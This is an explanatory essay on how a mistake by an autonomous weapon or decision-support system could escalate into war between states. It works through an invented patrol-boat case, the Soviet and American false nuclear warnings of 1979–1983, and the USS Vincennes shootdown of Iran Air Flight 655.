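# How an error by one autonomous military system could escalate into conflict between states

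## How one mistaken act can lead two states towards war

Armed forces increasingly use machines that can find, identify and attack targets with little human involvement. An autonomous system is a machine that, once activated, carries out a task such as selecting and attacking a target without further human decisions. A decision-support system is software that gives people assessments or recommendations but does not act. Both make mistakes. When a mistake kills another state's people or violates its border, that state's government has to decide whether it was attacked and how to respond, usually before it knows the facts. The danger is escalation, an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that at least one side considers significant.

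### An invented case

Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, claim the same reef. A's navy keeps an armed, uncrewed patrol boat there. Officers have activated it with a standing rule that lets it fire on any fast attack craft that comes within two nautical miles and ignores a radio warning. One night, in heavy rain, one of B's coastguard cutters heads for the reef at full speed to reach a fishing boat that is taking on water. The patrol boat's software misclassifies the cutter as a fast attack craft. The cutter's crew, busy with the distress call, do not answer the radio warning. The patrol boat fires, killing four of the crew.

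Escalation can run through five steps: an autonomous system makes an error, it acts on that error, the other state interprets the act, that state responds, and the first state responds in turn. The stopping point is the step at which a person, a rule, a delay or a message ends the escalation.

The error in this case is a wrong label, and escalation is easiest to stop at this stage. Many vessels broadcast their identity by radio, and a check against that broadcast would probably have caught the mistake, unless the cutter's captain had switched the transmitter off in disputed waters. A rule that treats every doubtful contact as unknown might also have worked, but the boat would then sometimes hold fire when it really was under attack.

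A's navy could have required an officer ashore to approve each use of force before the boat fired. This is often the first remedy people propose, but it is weakened by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. An officer who sees "attack craft" on a screen may simply approve the shot. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites reporting by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that picked bombing targets in Gaza, although it made errors as much as 10% of the time. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, attributes part of the problem to automation moving people from controlling a machine to watching it, since people are poor at spotting rare faults while they watch. It gives the example of Eastern Airlines Flight 401, which crashed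 in 1972 after its crew became absorbed in a faulty indicator light and missed a slow descent under autopilot. That is closer to inattention than to misplaced belief, but on a patrol boat the two would have much the same result. Cruder limits, such as allowing the boat only warning shots or keeping it away from waters where coastguards work, do not depend on anyone's alertness.

At the third step, B's coastguard headquarters knows from a garbled radio report that its cutter is burning, and knows that the shells came from one of A's naval vessels. Nobody there has seen how the software classified the cutter. A's navy might prevent escalation if it calls within minutes to admit firing the shots and orders its other boats back to port, especially if B's officers can watch them leave. If A's navy stays silent for six hours while its officers try to find out what their own boat did, B would probably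 suspect a deliberate attack.

If B's leaders conclude that this was an attack, some of their possible replies are much more dangerous than others. Sinking the patrol boat would kill nobody, but firing a missile at the shore station that runs it would kill A's sailors on A's soil. Leaders can also cancel a reply shortly before it is carried out. According to The Forge, President Trump ordered a strike on Iran in 2019 after its Revolutionary Guard destroyed an uncrewed American surveillance aircraft, then cancelled it less than an hour before it was due; the United States instead launched cyber-attacks on Iranian radar and missile batteries. Iran had fired on purpose, so the case doesn't involve a machine's error and is relevant only to how a reply can be stopped.

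A's counter-reply may be the hardest step to halt. Suppose B hits the shore station. A has now lost sailors of its own, and its leaders will be under strong pressure to hit back even if they know by then that their boat was at fault. If A's other boats are programmed to return fire, they could engage B's ships before ministers have met. Ioana Puscas of the UN's disarmament research institute writes in *AI and International Security* that the tempo of a conflict between AI systems may overtake efforts to calm it. A circuit breaker, a rule set in advance that halts automatic action when a threshold is crossed, would return the choice to people.

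An outside power can also intervene. In February 2018 an armed Iranian drone entered Israeli airspace from Syria, and Israel shot it down and struck the airbase that had launched it. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel attacked air defences and military positions near Damascus. According to The Forge, the exchange continued until Russia intervened. The drone's flight was also deliberate, and people directed every strike, but the incident shows how quickly the loss of a drone can lead to the loss of a crewed aircraft.

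### Accident, misjudgement and choice

People chose almost everything that followed the patrol boat's shots, so the phrase "accidental war" is imprecise. Deliberate escalation happens when a state knowingly crosses a line to send a signal or gain something. Accidental escalation comes from an act that no responsible authority intended, such as a malfunction or a mistaken launch. Inadvertent escalation comes from a deliberate act that those responsible did not expect the other side to see as escalatory. Puscas draws the same distinctions and adds that the categories can overlap.

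The quarrel over the reef could involve all three kinds of escalation. The boat's shots are accidental escalation. If B strikes A's shore station in what it considers fair retaliation for the cutter, but A regards any strike on its territory as the start of a war, B has escalated inadvertently. If A then sinks two frigates to punish B, A has escalated deliberately. Whether an accident alone has ever started a war is a separate question, though Puscas calls accidental wars relatively rare.

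The boat may have worked exactly as its engineers intended. Puscas points out that an AI-based system can act very differently from a commander in the same place without malfunctioning. A human captain might have noticed that the cutter was steering for the fishing boat. The shots would still count as accidental, because nobody in authority wanted to fire on a coastguard, but A's engineers could find no fault in the boat.

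If a decision-support system only displays a label and an officer gives the order to fire, A can no longer tell B that nobody ordered the shots. The officer ordered them because of a false belief, so the incident doesn't fit comfortably under either "accidental" or "inadvertent", and B's government would have even less reason to be forgiving.

### Three kinds of error

The first step can go wrong in different ways, and the differences matter later, when someone has to explain what happened.

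In a false detection, the system reports something that is not there. The patrol boat's radar might register a patch of rough sea as an approaching vessel. If the boat fires at empty water, the harm comes from how the crews of B's nearby ships interpret the gunfire.

A wrong identification gives a real object a false label, as with the cutter. Bad sensors, bad classification or old records can cause this. During the war with Iran in 2026, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating reports that the likely cause was outdated data in the targeting system, and that questions remain about the role of Maven, the Pentagon's AI command-and-control software.

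An outsider can deceive sensors by spoofing, which means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real, whereas jamming drowns out the real ones. A false satellite position could make the patrol boat's software place it in A's waters when it is in B's, so that every ship it meets looks like an intruder. Puscas distinguishes unintended safety failures from deliberate attacks. This matters because a third party that deceived the sensors may have wanted the clash. A's government might be telling the truth when it blames an intruder in its systems, but its statement would sound the same as an excuse.

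Governments know about these risks. In a 2023 paper for UN talks, which Puscas quotes, Russia listed wrong decisions "by system or operator" and loss of control through technical failure or hacking among the dangers of AI weapons.

### Why "it was the machine" is hard to prove

The damage to the cutter would look the same whether someone in A ordered the shots, the boat misclassified the cutter, or someone hacked the fire-control program. B can establish what hit its crew and where the shells came from, but not what anybody in A intended. A's word would not settle the matter, because A would report a malfunction if one had occurred, but might also claim one if it had ordered the shots to see how B would react. The essay in The Forge argues that people are more likely to mistake errors for deliberate acts when tension is already high, which is also when armed boats are most likely to be at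 the reef.

The boat's sensor recordings, its classification log and the rules loaded into it would be better evidence, and together they could show what happened. But A holds all of these and could alter them. Handing them over would also show B how the boats detect ships and when they fire, which A's navy has good reason to keep secret.

B might learn more from wreckage. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone sent to attack propane tanks at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, hit a wall and exploded, killing three civilians, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026). Forensic teams found no antenna and no link to a human operator, according to *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026). *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) describes the small,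 unencrypted Nvidia computer they did find, with its object-recognition code still readable.

This unusually good evidence supports the conclusion that software guided the final attack, but it shows much less about intent. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) notes that operators had directed the drone towards its target area. As the lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out, the operators chose a category of target, not a victim. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) also argues that when drones fly under jamming, nobody can verify what they detected or targeted, even afterwards. Given the Zaporizhzhia wreck, that claim is a little too strong where the hardware survives. Readable code shows what engineers trained a drone to look for, but not what its camera picked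 up in the last seconds.

B's investigators could not count on the same luck, because a careful navy would encrypt the boat's software. B's leaders would also have only hours, whereas the public account of the Zaporizhzhia strike came seven weeks after the explosion.

Proof of a malfunction would not clear A either. A built the boat, wrote the rule and sent the boat to the reef, so B can accept the whole technical explanation and still hold A responsible for four deaths. But proof could change B's estimate of what will happen next. If the shots were ordered, more may follow and there is a case for striking first, whereas B can wait if a fault caused them and A has switched the boats off.

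### Autonomous weapons in late 2026

Weapons that select their own targets already exist, though the patrol boat is invented. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe the Zaporizhzhia deaths were the first that Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Ukraine seems to have done so earlier. In 2024 it sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy whatever they encountered, and two Russian soldiers reportedly died, according to a summary of New Scientist's reporting in *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

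The evidence for Bakhmut is weaker and rests on the word of a drone manufacturer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), a Ukrainian-language account, explains that piloted drones sent to look afterwards found the bodies of Russian soldiers, and people concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. The test was a one-off, and a Ukrainian commander told reporters that his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people make the key decisions.

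In the cases made public so far, people still set the limits within which the weapon operates. In September 2026, Amir reported on a Swedish drone that picked its own target and struck it, but relied on a map that people had drawn (*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*). States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon, and talks in Geneva have not yet produced a treaty.

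On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic equipment across the armed forces (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon has asked for $74 billion for drones and counter-drone technology, according to The Wall Street Journal, cited in Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026).

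The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained an internal memo of 30 November that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for a first working capability. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, and the start-up money depends on a bill that may not pass, according to Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*. Much of what the command buys may be remotely piloted, but the plan still points towards many more uncrewed machines where rival forces meet.

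The two lethal cases so far provide little evidence about how a war might begin, because both happened during one. Russia and Ukraine were already attacking each other daily, so neither government had to ask whether a drone strike meant war. There is still no clear public case of one state's autonomous weapon mistakenly killing people from a state with which it is at peace. The Forge criticizes earlier writing on the subject for lacking real examples, but its own are mostly remotely piloted drones and a warship with an automated combat system.

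The evidence therefore has to come partly from older, less autonomous machinery, such as warning computers, air-defence systems and a missile launched by mistake. These cases are a fairly good guide to the last three steps, since people in governments still interpret an incident and decide how to respond. They are a poorer guide to the first two. In some of them, a person had time to question what the screen showed, but an autonomous boat would act without that check. Forty boats running the same software could also make the same mistake on the same night, which would be unlikely if each had a human captain.

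## False missile warnings in 1979, 1980 and 1983

Between November 1979 and September 1983, American and Soviet computers gave several false warnings of nuclear attack. These computers were decision-support systems and could not launch anything, so the false alarms mainly illustrate the first of the five steps, the error. The alarms also show how people used the minutes before anyone had to act.

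### Sunlight over Montana, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow where officers checked warnings from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. A false alarm was especially dangerous then because the United States was preparing to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe, and Soviet leaders worried that Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise planned for that autumn, was cover for an invasion. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs what probably happened in orbit.

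The satellites measured infrared light, which a rising missile's exhaust gives off strongly. Sunlit clouds also reflect infrared light into space, which can hide a missile's exhaust or look like one. Soviet designers therefore had the satellites view the American missile fields at a shallow angle, near the edge of the Earth as seen from orbit, so that reflected sunlight had to pass through a long stretch of air that absorbed much of it.

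That night Cosmos 1382, one of nine satellites that kept watch in rotation, was almost 32,000 km up. It was aligned with the sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, a main field of American intercontinental missiles. At this shallow angle, which occurs near the autumn equinox, clouds can reflect sunlight like mirrors instead of scattering it in every direction as they usually do. High clouds also have little air above them to absorb the light. A burst of reflected sunlight therefore entered the satellite's sensor, even though its viewing angle was meant to keep sunlight out.

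Forden and colleagues call this a guess. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently stationed a satellite over the eastern Atlantic that viewed the same fields from a very different angle, which fits the guess. Satellite images of two rocket launches, discussed in a 2008 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, also give it some support. Clouds near the Earth's edge, with the sun and satellite almost in line, looked considerably brighter than clouds in an image taken at local noon.

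The computer reported one launch, then four more as other clouds reflected sunlight. The General Staff seems to have been calling Petrov for information, so the system may have passed the warnings up the chain of command automatically.

Petrov's superiors had told him repeatedly to expect a massive American strike, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Five missiles therefore made no sense to him as the start of a war. Soviet radars had detected nothing, and he had what he later called "a funny feeling in my gut". Shipler (2022) recounts that Petrov put the odds at 50-50 and decided it was a false alarm.

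The blank radars were weaker evidence of a false alarm than they might seem. A missile from Montana needs about half an hour to reach its target, and Soviet radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, at most 15 minutes before impact. The radars would therefore have been blank for roughly the first half of a real attack. Petrov's early judgement rested heavily on the report of only five missiles and on the assumption that the United States would not plan so small an attack, which nobody in the bunker could check. A small strike, or a few missiles launched by mistake, would have looked much the same as the false alarm.

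### Exercise data and a faulty chip, 1979 and 1980

Computer faults caused the American false alarms, while the sensors worked properly. On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live warning display at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles from Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. The system automatically sent the warning to other command posts, whose screens showed an all-out attack.

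*A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) blames a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012), an introduction to declassified documents, calls that story a distortion. By its account, a test scenario moved from NORAD's test software into the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

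Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account of the 1979 false alarm for President Carter survives with White House aide Odom's covering memo, *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Brown wrote that officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed anomalies within 60 seconds. For instance, the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have tracked them were working normally and had found none. Officers on an emergency conference call dismissed the warning in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the time NORAD took for its own assessment at eight minutes.

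NORAD had meanwhile launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces also went on alert. Wright says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes, whereas Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert of any nuclear force. Brown's account is probably more reliable. He had reason to be reassuring, but his message was secret and Carter could easily have checked it.

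The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, protested to Carter within a week that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials called parts of his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". It isn't clear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed the alert at the time or whether Brezhnev had learned of it from the newspapers.

The false alarms of 1980 came from messages that NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screen received its data by a different route and showed no attack, and its officers could not see what the other posts were receiving.

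Brown described the 1980 false warnings to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 28 May, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. On 3 June, at about 2:26 a.m., it showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. In less than two minutes, the command had ordered bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines. Four minutes later, the display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen stayed clear until twelve minutes after the first warning, when it showed 200 missiles. Shortly afterwards, it showed 220 that had supposedly already landed.

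Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible order, and different posts were shown different attacks. Ending the incident still took more than half an hour. According to the senators, the Pentagon's duty officer upgraded the conference call to a more senior level to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the upgrade triggered a standard list of precautions, including the launch of the Pacific Command's airborne command post, which took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

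Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment to try to reproduce the fault, and it recurred. Engineers had installed a software fix to catch the error, but the fix did not detect it, and bomber crews started their engines again.

According to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, Stanford professor Scott Sagan argues that defence officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless individual for problems of organisation and design. The events of June support his argument, since the chip could produce a false warning of an attack only because someone had chosen to send blank attack warnings all day. NORAD afterwards changed the format of these messages. It also built a separate $16 million facility to keep tests away from the live system, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

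### Why most alarms are false, and what a second sensor changes

The United States guarded against false warnings mainly by looking for two different physical signs of a missile. Satellites detected the heat of its engine, and ground radars then tracked the object itself. Sunlight reflected off a cloud can look like engine heat to a satellite, but the cloud would not appear on radar as a moving warhead.

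In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described a minor alarm on 3 October 1979, when he was woken at four in the morning for a conference call about a missile apparently heading for the sea off Oregon. One radar had reported it "with high confidence". The duty officer considered bringing in Defense Secretary Brown and the national security adviser, but held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

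Alarms of this sort were routine. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 occasions between January 1979 and June 1980 when officers conferred about a detection that might have threatened North America. None was an attack. That does not mean the sensors were poor. When an event is extremely rare, even an excellent detector will produce mostly false alarms, and Bayes' rule shows why:

chance of attack, given an alarm = (chance of an alarm if there is an attack × chance of an attack) ÷ (overall chance of an alarm)

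Suppose, using invented figures, that a satellite system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one in 1,000 days without an attack. If the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, a million days would include an average of 10 attacks, of which the system would detect 9.9. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so about 1% of its alarms would be real.

Now add a radar system with the same error rates.

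| What officers see | Real attacks per million days | False alarms per million days | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite alarm, no radar available | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Satellite alarm, radar silent | 0.1 | 999 | 0.01% |
| Both alarm, errors independent | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |
| Both alarm, half the satellite's false alarms also affect the radar | 9.8 | 500 | 2% |

How much a second alarm adds to the first depends almost entirely on whether the two systems' errors are independent. If the systems go wrong for unrelated reasons, a double false alarm is a one-in-a-million event, so officers should take two alarms very seriously. But a second alarm adds almost no evidence if a shared computer or blind spot causes half of the errors.

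In November 1979, screens at four command posts showed the same attack because all four were displaying the same test data. An officer who telephoned another post to compare displays would have found that they matched. Officers discovered the error through information that reached them directly from the satellites and radars. The faulty chip of June 1980 was easier to catch because its output was erratic. If it had sent the same false number everywhere, the other posts would have had one fewer clue. The five launches reported to Petrov in 1983 were not independent pieces of evidence, since one alignment of the sun explained them all.

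A false alarm can also coincide with an unrelated event that seems to confirm it. Wright points out that the 1979 alarm would have been far more serious if the radars had detected some other missile launch at the same time. This was a realistic worry, because in March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles in a training exercise, and the path of one looked threatening enough for American officers to convene a senior conference.

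The calculation also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If a crisis raises the daily chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000, a lone satellite alarm is real about half the time, which matches Petrov's own estimate. Officers would then have much better reason to believe the alarm, even though the equipment's accuracy had not changed.

Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled a genuine attack that followed a burst of stray data. An enemy who could insert such data might do so to confuse the command posts before an attack.

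### Did Petrov prevent a nuclear war?

Petrov reported to the higher command centre that the alarm was false, according to Podvig (2025) in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, although Keating writes that he chose not to alert his superiors. Petrov's admirers credit him with saving the world, but if Podvig is right, other people also had a decision to make, and Podvig's description of Soviet procedure suggests that they would have been slow to launch.

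In peacetime, Soviet missile systems were physically unable to carry out a launch order. After a validated alarm, the General Staff would have set up a conference call that probably had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they could send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order without giving one. They would then wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Soviet planners had rejected launching on warning alone because their radars gave them too little time and they expected enough missiles to survive a first strike for them to retaliate.

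If this is right, a mistaken confirmation from Petrov would have led at most to a preliminary command and a wait for explosions, which would not have occurred.

Podvig himself notes that almost no documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are available, and that most of what is known comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. In a 2000 article, he, Forden and Postol had called the launch arrangements that night unclear and the incident "all but disastrous". Soviet leaders might also have departed from the procedure in a year when they feared an invasion.

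Podvig's detailed later account makes an immediate Soviet launch look unlikely. The more plausible danger was that each side would raise its readiness in response to the other. Podvig writes that the threshold for a preliminary command was not especially high. If American intelligence had noticed Soviet forces preparing to fire, American officers would have had a warning based on real activity and might have raised their own readiness. When journalists asked the Pentagon about such a chain reaction after the 1980 alarms, an unnamed official would say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Petrov's call made this sequence less likely, which is a considerable achievement even if he did not stop a launch.

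The delay built into Soviet procedure may not be permanent. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. Podvig thinks practice has probably changed little, because the geography is the same.

### If the response had been automatic

Soviet officials discussed an automatic response in the 1980s. Perimeter was a backup system for sending launch orders if the leadership had been killed, and in principle it could have done so without a human decision. Podvig concludes from Soviet documents that it never operated in that mode. Even if it had, it would have sent the orders only after nuclear explosions and the loss of the central command, so a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds, as in 1983, would not have triggered it.

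A cruder system that launched missiles whenever a warning computer reported an attack would have started a nuclear war in all three years, and within seconds in June 1980. Requiring a minimum number of incoming missiles would not have prevented every launch. A threshold based on Petrov's reasoning, which excluded attacks as small as five missiles, would have ruled out the 1983 alarm but not the 1979 one, when screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. A rule that required both satellites and radar to detect the attack independently would have prevented a launch every time.

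A well-designed machine could therefore have matched the people in these cases, if its designers had foreseen the kind of fault that occurred. Even foresight might not have been enough, since NORAD's engineers knew which error they were looking for on 6 June 1980 and still failed to catch it in software. The officers did not need to have foreseen the fault, because they could tell that 220 missiles had not already landed when there had been no explosions.

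Having people in the system does not guarantee that sort of judgement. Keating notes that the 2024 US-Chinese statement that AI should not have authority to launch nuclear weapons rests on faith in people like Petrov, though automation bias weakens that safeguard. The need to decide quickly weakens it further. The National Security Archive (2019) recounts that in the autumn of 1979 Odom argued against a new option to launch missiles while under attack, because warning systems were "just not good enough". Defenders of fast launch reply that an attack could destroy missiles left in their silos. Wright answers that submarines would survive to retaliate, so the option adds risk without much deterrence.

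In June 1980, Strategic Air Command's duty officers followed something close to an automatic rule. They were to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. Hart and Goldwater defended this as prudent, since bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape and starting their engines commits nobody to an attack. But the rule led the officers to alert the bombers again on 6 June, three days after the display had proved unreliable. The command then told them to compare the display with the sensors before alerting the bombers, under most conditions.

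## Misidentified aircraft: USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot missiles in 2003

Unlike the officers who saw false missile warnings between 1979 and 1983, air-defence crews have weapons they can fire at what is on their screens. They may have only a minute or two before an approaching aircraft is close enough to hit them. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one during the invasion of Iraq.

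Neither case involved a fully autonomous weapon. Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes, tracked aircraft and guided the missiles, but the captain turned the firing key, so Aegis served as a decision-support system in the decision to fire. The Patriot batteries were closer to autonomous because their software classified objects and their crews followed a largely automatic procedure.

### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

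Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and both attacked merchant ships in the Persian Gulf, where the US Navy was escorting tankers. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake and killed 37 sailors. American commanders then received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. By July 1988 Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civil and military aircraft, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend.

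In the official report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, the American rear admiral Fogarty (1988) reconstructed what happened next from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. At about 9:45 Iranian time, gunboats of Iran's Revolutionary Guard fired at a Vincennes helicopter. The cruiser sped north and took command of the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery, and at 10:13 both ships opened fire on the boats. Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule, and climbed towards the ships along a civil air route.

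The radar on the Vincennes detected the Airbus almost at once, 47 nautical miles away. An operator followed a standing instruction and labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. One of the cruiser's two main guns had jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell from the consoles in the combat information centre. Captain Will Rogers was watching the boats and relied largely on his officers to monitor aircraft.

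At about 10:20 the crew heard that the aircraft was an F-14. A minute later Rogers told his regional headquarters that he would shoot at 20 miles unless it turned away. The admiral there agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. The admiral could not check the identification himself because he had no usable data link to the cruiser. Rogers let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark, then fired two missiles at 10 miles. The aircraft had taken off just under seven minutes earlier, and Rogers had known of a possible air threat for less than four minutes.

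The operators on the Vincennes had radioed nine warnings, five on a military distress frequency and four on the civil one, which the pilots were probably not monitoring while they dealt with two sets of air traffic controllers. The warnings were also poorly worded, because addressing an "unknown aircraft" at a given course and speed did not make clear to the pilots that they were the ones in danger. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, a critical account, cites the Navy's admission that only one transmission was unmistakably meant for Flight 655. It came from the frigate USS Sides, 40 seconds before the launch.

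### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code. All aircraft can reply in what the Navy called Mode III, while Mode II is for military aircraft. The Airbus sent the same Mode III code, 6760, from take-off until the missiles hit. But on a separate device, the sailor supervising identification saw a Mode II reply of 1100, a code that intelligence officers had linked to Iranian F-14s.

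Fogarty traced the false reply to the way the device worked. The operator queried an aircraft by setting a "gate" around its position, and the device displayed replies from inside the gate, which did not move with the aircraft. The supervisor selected the Airbus as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, while the gate stayed over the airfield. Layers of air above the warm sea carried radio signals unusually far that morning, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have answered. The main Aegis computers never attached a Mode II reply to the Airbus.

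One officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. The others in the room did not dispute the F-14 label, and some began to report the aircraft as diving.

| Distance from the ship | Height recorded by Aegis | Heights that crew members later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nautical miles | about 10,000 ft | 9,000 ft; 10,500 ft; two others recalled a descent |
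| 15 nautical miles | about 11,000 ft | 11,000 ft; 7,700 ft |
| 10 nautical miles, at launch | 12,950 ft | 10,000 ft and falling; 7,800 ft |
| 8 nautical miles, at impact | 13,500 ft | 7,000 ft; 7,800 ft |

The figure of 7,800 feet was probably a real reading from 33 seconds after the first missile hit the Airbus, when the plane fell through that height. But a petty officer had also called out a falling altitude over the internal circuit before the launch, and Fogarty could not fully explain why. The petty officer may have been reading out the shrinking distance to the aircraft, and his listeners may have mistaken it for altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort evidence to fit what they expect.

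The officer advising Rogers on air threats had the correct altitude on his console. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote in his endorsement of the report that a quick look would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The adviser explained that he had trusted people he knew to be reliable. This is almost the reverse of automation bias, since the crew trusted one another's reports over a system that was accurate.

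A reused track number is another possible explanation. The Vincennes first followed Flight 655 as track 4474. The Sides, which shared data with the Vincennes, had numbered it 4131, and Aegis automatically matched the two tracks and kept 4131. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* describes a later reconstruction in which 4474 was then reassigned to an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone on the Vincennes who asked about 4474 would have got the wrong plane's details, with no on-screen warning that the number had been reassigned.

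Fogarty did not adopt this explanation, and he ruled out a mix-up in which 4131 stood for two aircraft. Yet his log shows that an operator called up 4474 for five seconds at 10:22 and found an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 and 450 knots, but the Airbus never went much above 385. The match with the 448-knot aircraft is hard to dismiss, though it doesn't account for every report of a descent. The tapes did not preserve what the captain and his closest advisers had on their consoles, so the question may never be answered.

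Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied on Aegis data alone, he "might not have engaged". But a more autonomous ship would not necessarily have spared the airliner, because Aegis could not tell one type of aircraft from another. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that without the F-14 report the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and that Rogers would have treated it the same way. A machine programmed to shoot any assumed enemy that kept approaching and ignored warnings would have fired too, perhaps at 20 miles, where Rogers held back. A rule that also required the aircraft to be descending would have saved it, so the outcome would have depended on how someone had written the rule months or years earlier.

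The crew of the Sides came close to stopping the attack. Her captain, David Carlson, told the Naval Institute's interviewer that he had judged the aircraft harmless because it was climbing, it was slow, its radar was off, and no F-14 had ever attacked a ship. When he heard Rogers announce that he would fire, Carlson went over his reasoning again and began to doubt it, because the cruiser had Aegis and an intelligence team. "He must know something I don't know," he recalled thinking. He trusted the reputation of Aegis, which he could not see, over his own correct judgement. His specialists recognised the civil code at about the moment the missiles left.

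### Why many Iranians think it was deliberate

Iran's government has never accepted that this was an innocent mistake. Its official position, according to doc.surf's encyclopaedia entry *Iran Air Flight 655*, is that the United States shot the airliner down recklessly and illegally after repeatedly provoking Iranian forces. Many Iranians go further and believe that the crew knew they were shooting at an airliner.

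The first American account strengthened that belief. The Vincennes' crew had reported destroying an F-14, and their description of the encounter reached Washington. Crowe told reporters that the aircraft had been flying at more than 500 mph, diving, and outside its air corridor. Fogarty's findings contradicted all three claims, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported. Iranians could easily take the corrections, which came weeks later, as a sign that the first account had been a cover story.

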